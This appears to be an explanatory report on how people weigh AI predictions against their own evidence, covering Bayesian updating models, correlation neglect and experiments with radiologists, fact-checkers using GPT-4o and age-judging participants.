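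This guarantee fails if the person overweights the AI. Suppose someone acts only when their belief exceeds 50%, and they start at 30%. If the AI's evidence should double the odds, their belief should rise to 46%, but with b at 1.5 it rises to 55% and they act when they shouldn't. The guarantee can also fail if d differs from 1. Suppose someone who acts above 20% starts at 15%, and the AI's prediction adds no new information. If seeing the prediction makes them halve their own log-odds, their belief rises to 30% and they again act when they shouldn't.

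The second result concerns signal dependence neglect, the general form of correlation neglect, in which a person reads the AI's prediction as if it did not depend on their own signal. Agarwal and colleagues prove that for any positive b and d and any threshold, there are signals for which this person decides worse with the AI than without it. The AI's prediction, read alone, can be strong enough to change the decision even though it adds almost nothing to what the person knows. Giving the AI less weight makes such cases rarer but can't rule them out. The proof doesn't show how common they are or whether the AI does harm on average.

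Whether an AI prediction helps depends on how much, and in which direction, the person changes their assessment compared with the correct change. If both changes go in the same direction and the person's is no larger than the correct one, the AI can only help. If the person's change goes in the right direction but is too large, the AI may help or harm. If the person's change goes in the wrong direction, the AI can only harm. Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI's likelihood ratio taken alone with the correct ratio given their radiologists' own assessments, and found that the two pointed in opposite directions in 22.5% of cases.

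### An update in the wrong direction

Suppose that 20% of patients have a condition, and that a radiologist gives one patient a 50% chance of having it while the AI gives 30%. The AI's prediction is above the base rate, so on its own it is weak evidence that the patient has the condition. It raises the odds from 1:4 to 3:7, a factor of about 1.7. A radiologist who treats this evidence as independent of their own multiplies their even odds by 1.7 and arrives at about 63%.

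Now suppose that among patients for whom a radiologist says 50% and the AI gives 30%, 35% have the condition. The radiologist should then lower their estimate from 50% to 35%. This could happen if the AI usually gives about 50% for images that a radiologist rates at 50%. An output of 30% is high for an average patient but low for a patient with such a suspicious image, so it is a reason to worry less.

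If the treatment is risky enough that the radiologist recommends it only above 60%, the AI prediction has made the decision worse. The radiologist would correctly have decided against treatment at 50% without the prediction, but now recommends it at 63%, when the correct probability is 35%.

### Two errors that partly cancel

Underweighting the AI reduces the harm in this example. A radiologist who gives the AI's evidence only half its weight raises their estimate from 50% to 57%. That is the wrong direction, but the change is too small to alter their decision to hold back.

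Sometimes the two errors cancel completely. In the example from the first section, the expert is at 75% and the AI is at 90%. With an even prior, if the AI's output already includes all the expert's evidence, the correct answer is 90%. The table shows what happens when the expert makes one error, both or neither.

| Weight on the AI's evidence | Allows for overlap? | Final odds | Final probability |
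|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | 9:1 | 90% |
| Full | No | 27:1 | 96% |
| Half | Yes | 5.2:1 | 84% |
| Half | No | 9:1 | 90% |

An expert who gives the AI too little weight and also ignores the overlap gets the right answer, because the two errors cancel out. Correcting only one error can therefore make the expert less accurate. If training only persuades them to give the AI full weight, they become overconfident, at 96%. If it only teaches them about overlap, their estimate is too low, at 84%.

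The expert's half weight is exactly right here only because the overlap also halves the AI's log-likelihood ratio. With less overlap, half weight would be too little. In the wrong-direction example, no positive weight is right, because the expert's belief needs to fall and the AI's prediction, read alone, can only raise it.

Bennouna reaches a similar conclusion in a model that has one parameter for awareness of the overlap and another for trust in the AI. Too little trust can compensate for correlation neglect, so the level of trust that makes decisions most accurate depends on how and where people use the AI. Bennouna separates the two errors by comparing the same workers with different AIs. On ChatBench, a dataset of people answering test questions with a chatbot's help, workers gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight that a Bayesian would. Correcting their trust would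 raise accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o and by almost nothing with the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, so even a very low weight on an AI may reduce accuracy only slightly.

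## The radiologist experiment

People may give an AI's prediction too little weight and also overlook how much of its information they already have, and one error can hide the other. Agarwal and colleagues looked for both errors in 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. In the August 2026 version of the study, the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The researchers conclude that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and also treated its evidence as independent of their own.

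### How the experiment worked

The X-rays came from 324 adult patients in Stanford's hospital system. For each reading, the radiologist saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with the AI's predictions, or with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied the history and the predictions separately so they could measure the effect of each and check whether one changed the effect of the other.

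The radiologists assessed a range of findings in each patient, but the main results cover two broad ones, airspace opacity (something other than air filling part of the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (a problem with the heart or the centre of the chest).

The experiment combined three designs, because no single one could answer every question.

| Design | Radiologists | Patients each | Arrangement |
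|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | 15 patients under each condition, no patient seen twice |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | Every patient under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | Every patient first without the AI, then with it |

Design 1 rules out memory of earlier readings, but it can't show how a radiologist revises an opinion about a particular patient. Design 2 can, provided the radiologists have forgotten the AI's earlier prediction. The two-week gap seems to have been long enough for that, because reports moved toward the AI's prediction in the session where it appeared but not in later ones. In Design 3, the AI cannot have influenced the unassisted readings, since they came first, but any change might also come from looking at the X-ray a second time.

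Most participants worked for teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for hospitals, but those in Design 2 worked for VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group. About 60% of all participants had used AI tools for radiology before. They disagreed with the experiment's reference diagnoses in roughly 19% of cases, about as often as the Stanford radiologists who had first read the same X-rays. A randomly assigned $120 bonus for accuracy also made no detectable difference, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the results.

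The reference diagnoses came from five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital, who each read all 324 cases with the clinical history. A finding counted as present if their average probability for it was above 50%. By this standard, about 15% of the diagnoses were positive, counting the two findings in each patient separately.

### How accurate the AI was

Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI with the radiologists using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a reader gives two ill patients probabilities of 80% and 40%, and three healthy patients 50%, 20% and 10%. The reader ranks five of the six possible pairs of an ill and a healthy patient correctly, so the AUC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a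 perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order matters, so a reader who halved every probability would have the same AUC.

The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. The researchers used a logistic regression to find the best way to combine a radiologist's unassisted report with the AI's prediction. The combination had an AUC of 0.88, higher than 86% of the radiologists. The radiologists' reports therefore contained useful information that the AI's predictions didn't, though the gain over the AI alone was small.

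The AI's performance relative to the radiologists varied by finding. It beat 89% of them at detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but only 42% at detecting edema, a build-up of fluid.

### The average effect

The radiologists gave the AI's predictions some weight. With the X-ray alone, their probabilities differed from the AI's by about 21 percentage points on average, and seeing its predictions reduced the difference by 18.3%.

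Seeing the AI's predictions did not, on average, bring the radiologists closer to the diagnostic standard. Agarwal and colleagues measured how far each reported probability was from the correct answer, which is 100% for a positive case and 0% for a negative one. The average gap was 22.6 percentage points with the X-ray alone. It rose by an estimated 0.3 points with the AI, with a standard error of 0.4, so an average improvement of more than half a point is unlikely. The radiologists also took about 4% longer per reading with the AI.

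Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the deviation by 0.9 points, or 4.0%. The reduction was about the same with and without the AI. The researchers take this as evidence that radiologists have useful information that the AI lacks.

The finding that clinical history helped is less robust than the finding that the AI did not. After the researchers corrected the radiologists' probabilities for poor calibration, the effect of history shrank to 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. It was also indistinguishable from zero in cases where the specialists' average was clearly above or below 50%. The specialists had read the history themselves, so participants who saw it had the same information as the people they were trying to match.

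### Gains and losses that cancel

The average combines large gains and large losses in accuracy. When the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%, the radiologists who saw its prediction came closer to the standard. Many had given such patients too high a probability and lowered it. When the AI's prediction was uncertain, between about 20% and 60%, seeing it made the radiologists less accurate. On average, they raised their probabilities, although the evidence supported lowering them.

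Agarwal and colleagues also grouped the cases by how the change that the AI's evidence would justify on its own compared with the correct change, given what the radiologist already knew. As the previous section explained, someone who ignores the overlap should improve in the first group below and do worse in the last. The table shows how much the AI changed the deviation from the standard in each group, and how much the deviation would have changed for someone who combined the evidence correctly. Negative numbers are improvements.

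| AI's evidence read alone | Share of cases | Observed change (points) | Change for a Bayesian (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no stronger than the correct change | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Right direction, too strong | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

Weighting each observed change by its share of cases gives −2.4, +1.7 and +0.9 points, which add up to about +0.2. Smaller losses in most cases therefore offset a large gain in a quarter of them. The same calculation for the Bayesian gives an improvement of about 7.7 points, roughly a third of the radiologists' usual deviation. Some of that improvement would come from correcting the radiologists' poor calibration, because the benchmark accounts for how often their 30% or 70% estimates turn out to be right.

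### Estimating the two weights

To find out which errors produced this pattern, the researchers estimated Grether's rule, where b is the weight on the AI's evidence and d is the weight on the radiologist's own. Estimating the rule requires reports from the same radiologist on the same patient with and without the AI, so they used only Designs 2 and 3, which have 11,420 pairs of reports from 68 radiologists.

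Working from the radiologist's unassisted report, Agarwal and colleagues calculated what the AI's prediction should have added. By Bayes' rule,

log-likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction = log-odds given the AI's prediction and the radiologist's report − log-odds given the report alone

The classifier described earlier supplies the first term on the right, and the second comes directly from the report. For a radiologist who ignores the overlap, the calculation instead subtracts the log-odds of the finding's base rate from the log-odds given the AI's prediction alone.

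To keep noise in the reports from distorting the weights, the researchers used the instruments mentioned earlier. These included the average log-odds that other radiologists gave the same case, the AI's log-odds, and the correct changes calculated from other radiologists' reports.

The researchers chose the values of b and d that made the remaining errors as nearly unrelated to the instruments as possible. A J-statistic measures any remaining relationship, so a lower value means a better fit. The researchers compared three accounts of how radiologists treat the overlap.

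| How radiologists treat the overlap | b | d | J-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| They allow for it, one finding at a time | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| They allow for it across all of a patient's findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The account in which radiologists ignore the overlap fits best, and statistical tests reject the other two in its favour. In every row, b is well below d, so radiologists underweight the AI whichever account is used. The estimated amount of underweighting does depend on the account, because b is twice as large in the last row as in the first.

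The uncertain predictions explain much of the difference in fit. Radiologists raised their probabilities for patients with these predictions on average, whereas a Bayesian would have lowered them, as would someone who underweighted the AI but allowed for the overlap. Of the models the researchers compared, only the one with both errors reproduces the increase.

That model predicts the direction of each change in accuracy correctly but still understates its size. For the groups in the earlier table, it predicts changes of −1.8, +0.1 and +2.3 points, while the observed changes were −9.5, +3.2 and +4.2. Noise may account for some of the gap. The grouping depends partly on the unassisted report, so cases where a radiologist made a one-off mistake are more likely to fall into the group with the most to gain, and a fresh reading would improve many of those cases even without an AI.

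### What the weights mean for a patient

Take the expert from the first section, who starts with an even prior, arrives at 75% and sees an AI prediction of 90%. Their own log-odds are 1.10 and the AI's are 2.20. With the estimated weights, the expert's final log-odds are

0.88 × 1.10 + 0.26 × 2.20 = 1.54

This is a probability of about 82%. The correct answer was 96%, 90% or 75%, depending on the overlap. With the estimated weights, the expert's probability is therefore too low in the first two situations and too high in the third, where the AI's prediction adds nothing new.

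In practice the prior is rarely 50%. Suppose 15% of patients have a finding, a radiologist gives one patient a 10% chance of having it, and 40% of patients with the same AI prediction have it. The prediction multiplies the odds by about 3.8 relative to the base rate, and with the estimated weights, the radiologist's probability rises from 10% to 17%. Part of this rise would happen without any evidence from the AI, because d is below 1 and so even a prediction equal to the base rate would raise the radiologist's probability to about 13%.

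Now suppose the radiologist gives a patient a 40% chance of disease and the AI's prediction implies only 5%. The same weights lower the radiologist's estimate to 34%. If the patient is healthy, this is an improvement, but the estimate is still far above the AI's.

### Which radiologists benefited

On the two main findings, 48% of the radiologists were more accurate with the AI than without it. One would expect a figure near half if the average effect is about zero, and it doesn't show whether the AI reliably helps some radiologists and reliably hurts others.

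Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, examined how the AI's effect varied among 140 of the radiologists, using all 15 findings for which the AI made predictions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.4-point decrease to a 1.3-point increase. The range was much wider for the overall judgement of whether an X-ray was abnormal, from a 5.6-point decrease to an 8.9-point increase.

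The usual measures of experience did not predict which radiologists would gain from AI assistance. Yu and colleagues tested years in practice, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools. When they combined all three to predict who would benefit more, the group expected to benefit more improved by 0.07 points and the other group by 0.09.

Less accurate radiologists did not reliably gain more from the AI either, although they appear to in a simple analysis. A radiologist who happens to misread a case without the AI will probably read it better next time, with or without the AI. The same error therefore makes the radiologist look both less skilled and more responsive to the AI. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on the same cases, each extra point of unassisted error was associated with about 0.3 points of improvement. The relationship was no longer statistically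 significant when they used separate cases.

The AI's accuracy did matter. Inaccurate predictions made radiologists less accurate, both on all findings combined and on half of the individual findings. A hospital that wanted to give the AI only to the radiologists who would benefit would therefore learn little from their experience.

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed data from all 227 radiologists and found that skill does help to predict how much they benefit from AI, once one also considers how well they know their own accuracy. Among radiologists whose confidence was equally realistic, those who were one standard deviation less accurate gained about 0.7 percentage points more accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose average confidence was one standard deviation closer to their actual accuracy gained about 0.5 percentage points more.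 But the second result was no longer statistically significant when Martin measured how realistic their confidence was by comparing it with accuracy separately at ten levels of confidence.

### Is the expert standard good enough?

The specialists' consensus can be wrong. Many chest findings have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors order it mainly for patients they already suspect are ill. The specialists' opinions at least cover every patient. But if the specialists tend to make the same mistakes as the participants, and the AI doesn't, some correct AI predictions will count as errors and the benchmark weight on the AI will be too low.

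Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with other standards, including one based on the unassisted reports of the other participants. These standards matched the original in at least 88.9% of cases, but calling every case negative would match it almost as often, since about 85% of cases are negative.

How many radiologists the AI beat depends on the standard used to judge accuracy. It beat only 43% of them, instead of 78%, when the standard was the consensus of participants who had seen the clinical history, and 48% when it was the consensus of those who had seen only the X-ray. The 43% and 48% figures could be too low, because the participants' consensus may favour people who were trained like them and make the same mistakes. Still, they make it less clear that most radiologists would have done better by copying the AI.

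The lack of an average benefit depends less on the choice of standard. For radiologists without the clinical history, the AI's estimated effect ranged from a 0.6-point improvement to a 1.9-point deterioration across standards. The pattern of gains and losses also stayed qualitatively the same.

### Is accuracy measured well?

The deviation from the standard rewards extreme answers. If a patient's correct probability is 30%, a report of 30% has an expected deviation of 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 30 = 42 points. A report of 10% is less accurate, but its expected deviation is only 34 points. An AI that rightly moves a radiologist from 10% to 30% therefore appears to make the radiologist less accurate.

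The researchers also found losses in the follow-up decisions, but in measuring them they counted a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. The radiologists evidently thought a miss was worse, since they recommended follow-up in 31% of cases, about twice the share that were positive. The median radiologist's choices implied that a miss was twice as bad as a false alarm. Someone with those priorities may sensibly accept more errors in total when the AI is uncertain.

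So poorer scores on uncertain predictions do not by themselves prove that the radiologists reasoned badly. The comparison with the Bayesian benchmark is stronger evidence, because the benchmark's scores on the same flawed measure improved where the radiologists' scores got worse.

The AI appears more helpful on other measures. Yu and colleagues sorted radiologists into five groups by their unassisted AUC. In the three groups with the highest scores, the AI raised the AUC by 0.02 to 0.07, while its effect in the other two was unclear. The AI may therefore have helped many radiologists to rank patients correctly even though their probabilities came no closer to the standard. Martin counted a report as correct if it was on the right side of 50% and found that accuracy across the 15 findings rose from 90.09% to 90.61%. The gains are modest, but "no improvement on average" is too broad a summary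 of the data.

### Do the estimates show neglect?

When the researchers corrected the radiologists' own probabilities for poor calibration, b and d were almost equal, and the account in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fitted best. But in the version that allows for overlap across all findings, b rose to 1.10 and d was 0.89, which would mean automation bias. Agarwal and colleagues describe their results as robust to calibration. The evidence that radiologists ignored the overlap is robust, but the evidence that they underweighted the AI is much less so.

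The AI's calibration also matters. Its predictions averaged about 31% in Design 1, where only 16% of patients had airspace opacity and 13% had a cardiomediastinal abnormality. If that average refers to these two findings, the predictions were about twice as high as they should have been. A radiologist who took a prediction of 40% at face value would then raise a low estimate too far, even after accounting for any overlap. The estimation corrects the AI's predictions against the standard, but the radiologists didn't have that correction.

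The researchers also chose among the models after collecting the data. Agarwal (2022), in *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*, registered Design 2 in advance and listed modeling automation bias or neglect as one of its purposes, but did not register the procedure for estimating and comparing the models. When the researchers applied that procedure to all the findings with AI predictions, the same model fit best, with b at 0.26 and d at 1.07. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of findings, though a model they did not consider might fit better.

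### Could fear of liability explain it?

Radiologists who fear being sued for a missed diagnosis may be willing to raise their probability estimates after seeing the AI's prediction but reluctant to lower them. That could explain why the radiologists in the experiment raised their estimates when the AI was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues tested the simplest version of this idea, the max rule, in which a radiologist reports the higher of their own probability and the AI's.

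A radiologist who follows the max rule never lowers a probability. But when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, the radiologists lowered theirs on average, and their assessments improved most clearly in these cases. The max rule cannot produce that improvement, and it fitted the data worse than the model with both errors.

This rules out a strict refusal to revise downward, but radiologists might still be less willing to lower a probability after seeing the AI's prediction than to raise one. The max rule does not represent that milder caution. The participants also knew they were reading old cases, so no patient could sue them, although habits formed in practice may have carried over.

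### Would experience or a newer AI help?

Before they started, the radiologists had little chance to learn how the AI behaved beyond reading about its accuracy and seeing the 50 examples. In Design 2, they used it over four sessions, but its effect on their accuracy did not detectably change across sessions. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought it inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice.

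Years of use can change behaviour much more. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the AI flagged, but by the second year this had fallen to 12%. Some radiologists still rejected half of the flagged cases, while others accepted nearly all.

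The radiologists may have agreed with the AI more because they learned when it was right or because they stopped checking it as carefully, so the increase in agreement does not necessarily reflect better judgement. Patient mortality did not change, and Goldsmith-Pinkham interprets the results as improved workflow without worse outcomes. The study shows that the weight people give an AI's predictions in their first few hours of using it may not last.

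The AI in the experiment was also an older type of image classifier, published in 2019, that reduced each X-ray to 320 by 320 pixels and gave only a list of probabilities. A more accurate system could help radiologists more, but it could also do more harm when a radiologist ignores the overlap, as the previous section explained.

Studies of other tools have also often found small or uncertain benefits. *The virtual reference radiologist* tested a broader AI assistant in 2023. Radiologists included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75.4% of 240 readings without help and 78.3% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The gains were largest for less experienced radiologists and for CT and MRI scans. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026), a meta-analysis of three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement from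 AI assistance for either junior or senior radiologists.

In another meta-analysis, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026), doctors working with an AI performed worse on X-rays than on CT or MRI scans, and junior doctors performed worse than senior ones after adjustment for the type of scan. These comparisons cover how well doctors performed with the AI, not how much they improved, so junior doctors may still have gained more from it.

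## Distrust of the AI or overconfidence in oneself

People who move too little toward an AI's prediction may have too little faith in the AI or too much in their own evidence. Those who distrust the AI need to learn how accurate it is, while overconfident people need to learn how often they are wrong. The radiologists' estimated weights suggest that they distrusted the AI, but an experiment with 3,501 online fact-checkers found mainly overconfidence.

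### Telling the two apart

Suppose half of all statements are true. A person's own research on one statement gives odds of 2:1 (67%) that it is true, and an independent AI gives odds of 1:4 (20%). The correct combined odds are 1:2 (33%), but the person could arrive at 50% through either distrust or overconfidence. A distrustful person might read their own evidence correctly but give the AI's log-odds half weight, which turns 1:4 into 1:2. An overconfident person might read the AI correctly but give their own log-odds double weight, which turns 2:1 into 4:1.

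| Own evidence | AI | Correct answer | Distrustful person | Overconfident person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 67% | 50% | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 33% | 20% |

The last two rows distinguish the two people. Only the overconfident person is wrong when the AI adds no information, and only the distrustful person is wrong when they have no evidence of their own. In Grether's rule, b is the weight on the AI's evidence and d is the weight on one's own. The distrustful person has b = 0.5 and d = 1, and the overconfident person has b = 1 and d = 2. Both show automation neglect because they give the AI's evidence half the weight they give their own.

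In log-odds, b is how much a person's final belief changes for each unit change in the AI's prediction when their own evidence stays the same. Distrust of the AI makes b too small. Similarly, d is how much the final belief changes for each unit change in the person's own evidence when the AI's prediction stays the same, and overconfidence makes d too large.

Yes-or-no answers cannot distinguish the overconfident person from the distrustful one. The overconfident person's final log-odds are always exactly twice the distrustful person's, so both fall on the same side of 50%. To tell them apart, researchers need stated probabilities and a measure of how strong each person's own evidence was.

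The wrong remedy can also create a new error. If a campaign to increase trust persuaded the overconfident person to double the weight they give the AI's predictions, their yes-or-no answers would be correct, but their probabilities would be too extreme. For example, if the AI predicted 20% and they had no evidence of their own, they would say 6%.

### The fact-checking experiment

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked people to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Agarwal and Moehring had also worked on the radiologist study. The participants, recruited through the website Prolific, roughly matched US adults in age, sex and ethnicity. In July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each with the AI's help. In September, another 2,000 judged 40 each under five arrangements, including one that always showed them the AI's assessment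 and one that never did.

For each statement, participants could follow a link to a Google search and consult any other source before giving a probability on a slider. They earned 35 cents for each statement they put on the correct side of 50%, and more accurate probabilities raised their chance of winning $20. After each answer, they saw whether the statement was true. The statements came from a research database in which annotators had labelled each one, and about 65% were true.

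The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, without internet access. The researchers asked it whether each statement was true or false and recorded the probabilities it gave to the words "true" and "false". They replaced each resulting score with the share of similarly scored statements that were true. Participants learned that these assessments were calibrated and answered questions to check that they understood what this meant.

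The AI alone would have classified 73.3% of the statements correctly. In the first stage, participants who saw its assessments got 73.5% right. When the AI's assessment was 50%, they were right about 62% of the time, so they had useful information of their own. But when its assessment was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it. This shows that they gave the AI too little weight relative to their own evidence, but not whether the cause was distrust of the AI or overconfidence in themselves.

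Participants' stated probabilities suggest overconfidence. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called certainly false and 16% of those they called certainly true. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy was worst among people who reported using no outside sources.

### Recovering the rule people used

To estimate b and d, the researchers needed to know how informative each participant's own evidence was. In the radiologist study, they inferred this from readings of the same case with and without the AI. The fact-checkers judged each statement only once, so the researchers compared the distributions of answers with and without the AI's assessment.

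The researchers began with the answers participants gave without the AI. If 70% of the statements that participants rated 85% likely to be true were true, their evidence supported a probability of 70%. Correcting the ratings this way gives a calibrated measure of people's own evidence. The researchers could also see how that evidence varied with the AI's assessment, which they knew but the participants didn't.

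The next step was to match people's answers to their evidence by rank. Suppose that, for statements the AI put at 80%, evidence worth 70% is stronger than 40% of the evidence people have. Then, among people who saw the AI's 80%, the answer that is higher than 40% of the others comes from someone whose own evidence is worth 70%. Repeating this for every combination of evidence and AI assessment reveals the whole rule people use to combine the two.

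People who see the AI's assessment may search less, which would weaken their own evidence. The researchers adjusted for this using how long people took, whether they clicked the search link and whether they reported using outside sources. The method also assumes that everyone used the same rule and that stronger evidence always produced a higher answer.

### Mostly overconfidence

The fact-checkers' estimated beliefs responded much too strongly to their own evidence and only slightly too weakly to the AI's assessment. In Grether's rule, the weight on their own evidence (d) was 1.6 and the weight on the AI's assessment (b) was 0.8. Both should have been close to 1 because the fact-checkers' evidence overlapped little with the AI's. The correlation between their unassisted assessments and the AI's was only 0.13 among true statements and 0.20 among false ones.

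Agarwal and colleagues then calculated how much more accurate the fact-checkers would have been without these errors. Correcting only overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, correcting only distrust by 0.1 points, and correcting both by 2.2 points.

The estimated weights help explain the large difference. For a yes-or-no answer, the ratio of b to d matters most, and it was 0.5 when it should have been about 1. Lowering d from 1.6 to 1 would raise the ratio to 0.8, while raising b from 0.8 to 1 would raise it only to 0.63.

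A separate comparison needs fewer assumptions. The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a statement was true from the AI's assessment and the answer a participant gave after seeing it. The classifier was right 75.3% of the time and the participants 73.3%, so at least 7.7% of the participants' wrong classifications came from combining the evidence badly. The true share could be higher, because the classifier received each participant's answer only as a single number, without everything the participant knew behind it.

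The evidence that overconfidence was the cause is weaker than the evidence that people combined information badly. The researchers preregistered the experiment in July 2024 as *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* and amended the plan before the second stage, but they did not preregister the analysis of belief updating.

Random variation in people's answers can also look like overconfidence. If someone whose evidence supports an answer of 80% sometimes says 70% and sometimes 90%, their answers of 90% will be too high on average, even if they have no general tendency to exaggerate. In a simple model with normally distributed evidence, noise half as large as the spread of the evidence would produce a d of 1.25 on its own, and noise about three-quarters as large would produce 1.6. Some of the estimated overconfidence may therefore be inconsistency, which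 teaching people to be more modest would not remove.

### Less effort, but little loss of evidence

Participants could also have done worse than the AI because seeing its assessment made them work less. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave a 50% chance. Across all statements, they spent an average of 44.6 seconds with the AI's assessment and 48.3 seconds without it. They used outside sources for 63% of statements with the assessment and 69% without it.

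This had little effect on the quality of their own evidence. On its own, that evidence would have led to the correct answer only 0.1 percentage points less often when they saw the AI's assessment. The loss was 2.7 points for statements that the AI rated below 25%, though this estimate has a standard error of 1.3 points. Searching less can also be sensible if the AI is confident and a search is unlikely to change the answer.

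### Why the radiologists look different

The fact-checking paper suggests that professionals such as radiologists know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to advice. A third experiment, in which people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, weakens this explanation. The table gives the estimated weights to one decimal place.

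| Experiment | Task | Measure of a person's own evidence | b | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Reading X-rays | Stated probability without the AI | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| *Learning from an Unknown DGP* | Judging ages | Stated probability before seeing the AI | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Checking statements | Probability corrected for calibration | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Judging ages takes no professional training, yet the weights in that experiment look more like the radiologists'. Both experiments measure people's own evidence by the probability they stated without the AI. This method hides overconfidence if people exaggerate equally with and without the AI.

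Without the AI, the overconfident person in the first example states a probability of 80%, although their evidence supports only 67%. After seeing the AI's 20%, they say 50%, which is the correct combination of 80% and 20%. Measured against their own first statement, their b and d are both 1, so they look perfectly Bayesian. Only a comparison with the 67% that their evidence supports reveals the error.

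By the same reasoning, if the fact-checkers exaggerated by a factor of 1.6 both with and without the AI, the radiologist study's method would give them a d of about 1. The two groups' values of d may therefore differ mostly because the studies used different methods. Recalibrating the radiologists' reports lowered d to 0.64, which doesn't indicate overconfidence, but recalibrating the reports made with the AI would remove exaggeration from those too.

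The method does not explain why b was so much lower for the radiologists than for the fact-checkers, since exaggerating one's own evidence leaves b unchanged. But the size of the gap is uncertain, because recalibrating the radiologists' reports raised their b to 0.60, not far below the fact-checkers' 0.8.

The fact-checkers also knew more about their AI than the radiologists did. They knew that its assessments were calibrated, and they saw the correct answer after every statement. The radiologists had seen only 50 examples of their AI's output, and its probabilities tended to be too high. Participants in the photograph experiment, whose b was in between, did not know how often the AI was right. These results are consistent with people giving an AI more weight when they know more about it, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

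Differences between the tasks may also matter. A fact-checker who looks up a statement often has evidence that GPT-4o lacked, while a radiologist and an AI examine the same image. Some radiologists also gave their own answer before seeing the AI's prediction, whereas the fact-checkers saw the AI's assessment together with the statement. People may be more reluctant to change an answer they have already given.

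It is also unclear whether professionals know how accurate they are. Goldsmith-Pinkham examined cases in which radiologists diagnosed a blood clot in the lungs although the AI had found none. In 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment may also have dissolved some of the clots.

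### Accuracy and confidence in the "ABCs" experiment

If overconfidence is the main problem, people who know how accurate they are should gain more from an AI. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* with 732 people recruited through Prolific. Each participant looked at 160 photographs, half of them of people over 21, and stated the probability that each person was over 21. They received no feedback, and more accurate probabilities raised their chance of a $5 bonus.

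The researchers randomly assigned 493 participants to see an AI's predictions for half of the photographs, and 239 to see no predictions. They told the first group that the AI was calibrated, and that it was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

The photographs that everyone judged without the AI provided measures of each participant's ability and calibration. Ability was the share of answers on the correct side of 50%. Calibration was the gap between that share and the participant's average confidence, and a smaller gap means better calibration. An answer of 20% counts as 80% confidence that the person pictured is not over 21. A participant who is right 65% of the time and 75% confident on average has a gap of 10 points.

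Without the AI, participants in the control group were right about 65% of the time. The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points on average. Among equally well-calibrated people, the gain was 2.2 points smaller for those whose accuracy was one standard deviation higher. Among equally accurate people, the gain was 1.4 points larger for those whose calibration was one standard deviation better. The table shows the gains these estimates imply, in percentage points, for people one standard deviation above or below average on each measure.

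| | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| More accurate | 2.7 | 5.4 |

The people who gained most were therefore those who were not very good at the task and knew it. But 68% of the people who saw the AI's predictions did worse than they would have by simply following them.

The gap in accuracy between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 5.8 points without the AI and 3.9 with it. Caplin and colleagues estimated that it would fall to 2.3 if everyone were also perfectly calibrated, meaning that they had correct beliefs about their own accuracy. This assumes that people whose calibration improved would use the AI like those who were already well calibrated. The experiment didn't test that assumption, because it randomised access to the AI but did not change anyone's calibration.

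### Self-knowledge or just less confidence?

About 80% of the participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 points. Among overconfident people of equal accuracy, the less confident ones are better calibrated. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of the participants working alone, so almost anyone would have gained by relying on it more. The result may therefore show only that less confident people follow an AI more, and that following this AI usually helped.

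The online appendix to Caplin and colleagues' ABCs paper gives some support to this reading. Seeing a correct AI prediction raised accuracy by 13.6 points, and seeing a wrong one lowered it by 17.4. People who were one standard deviation more confident gained 2.5 points less from correct predictions. They seemed to lose 1.9 points less from wrong ones, though that difference could be due to chance.

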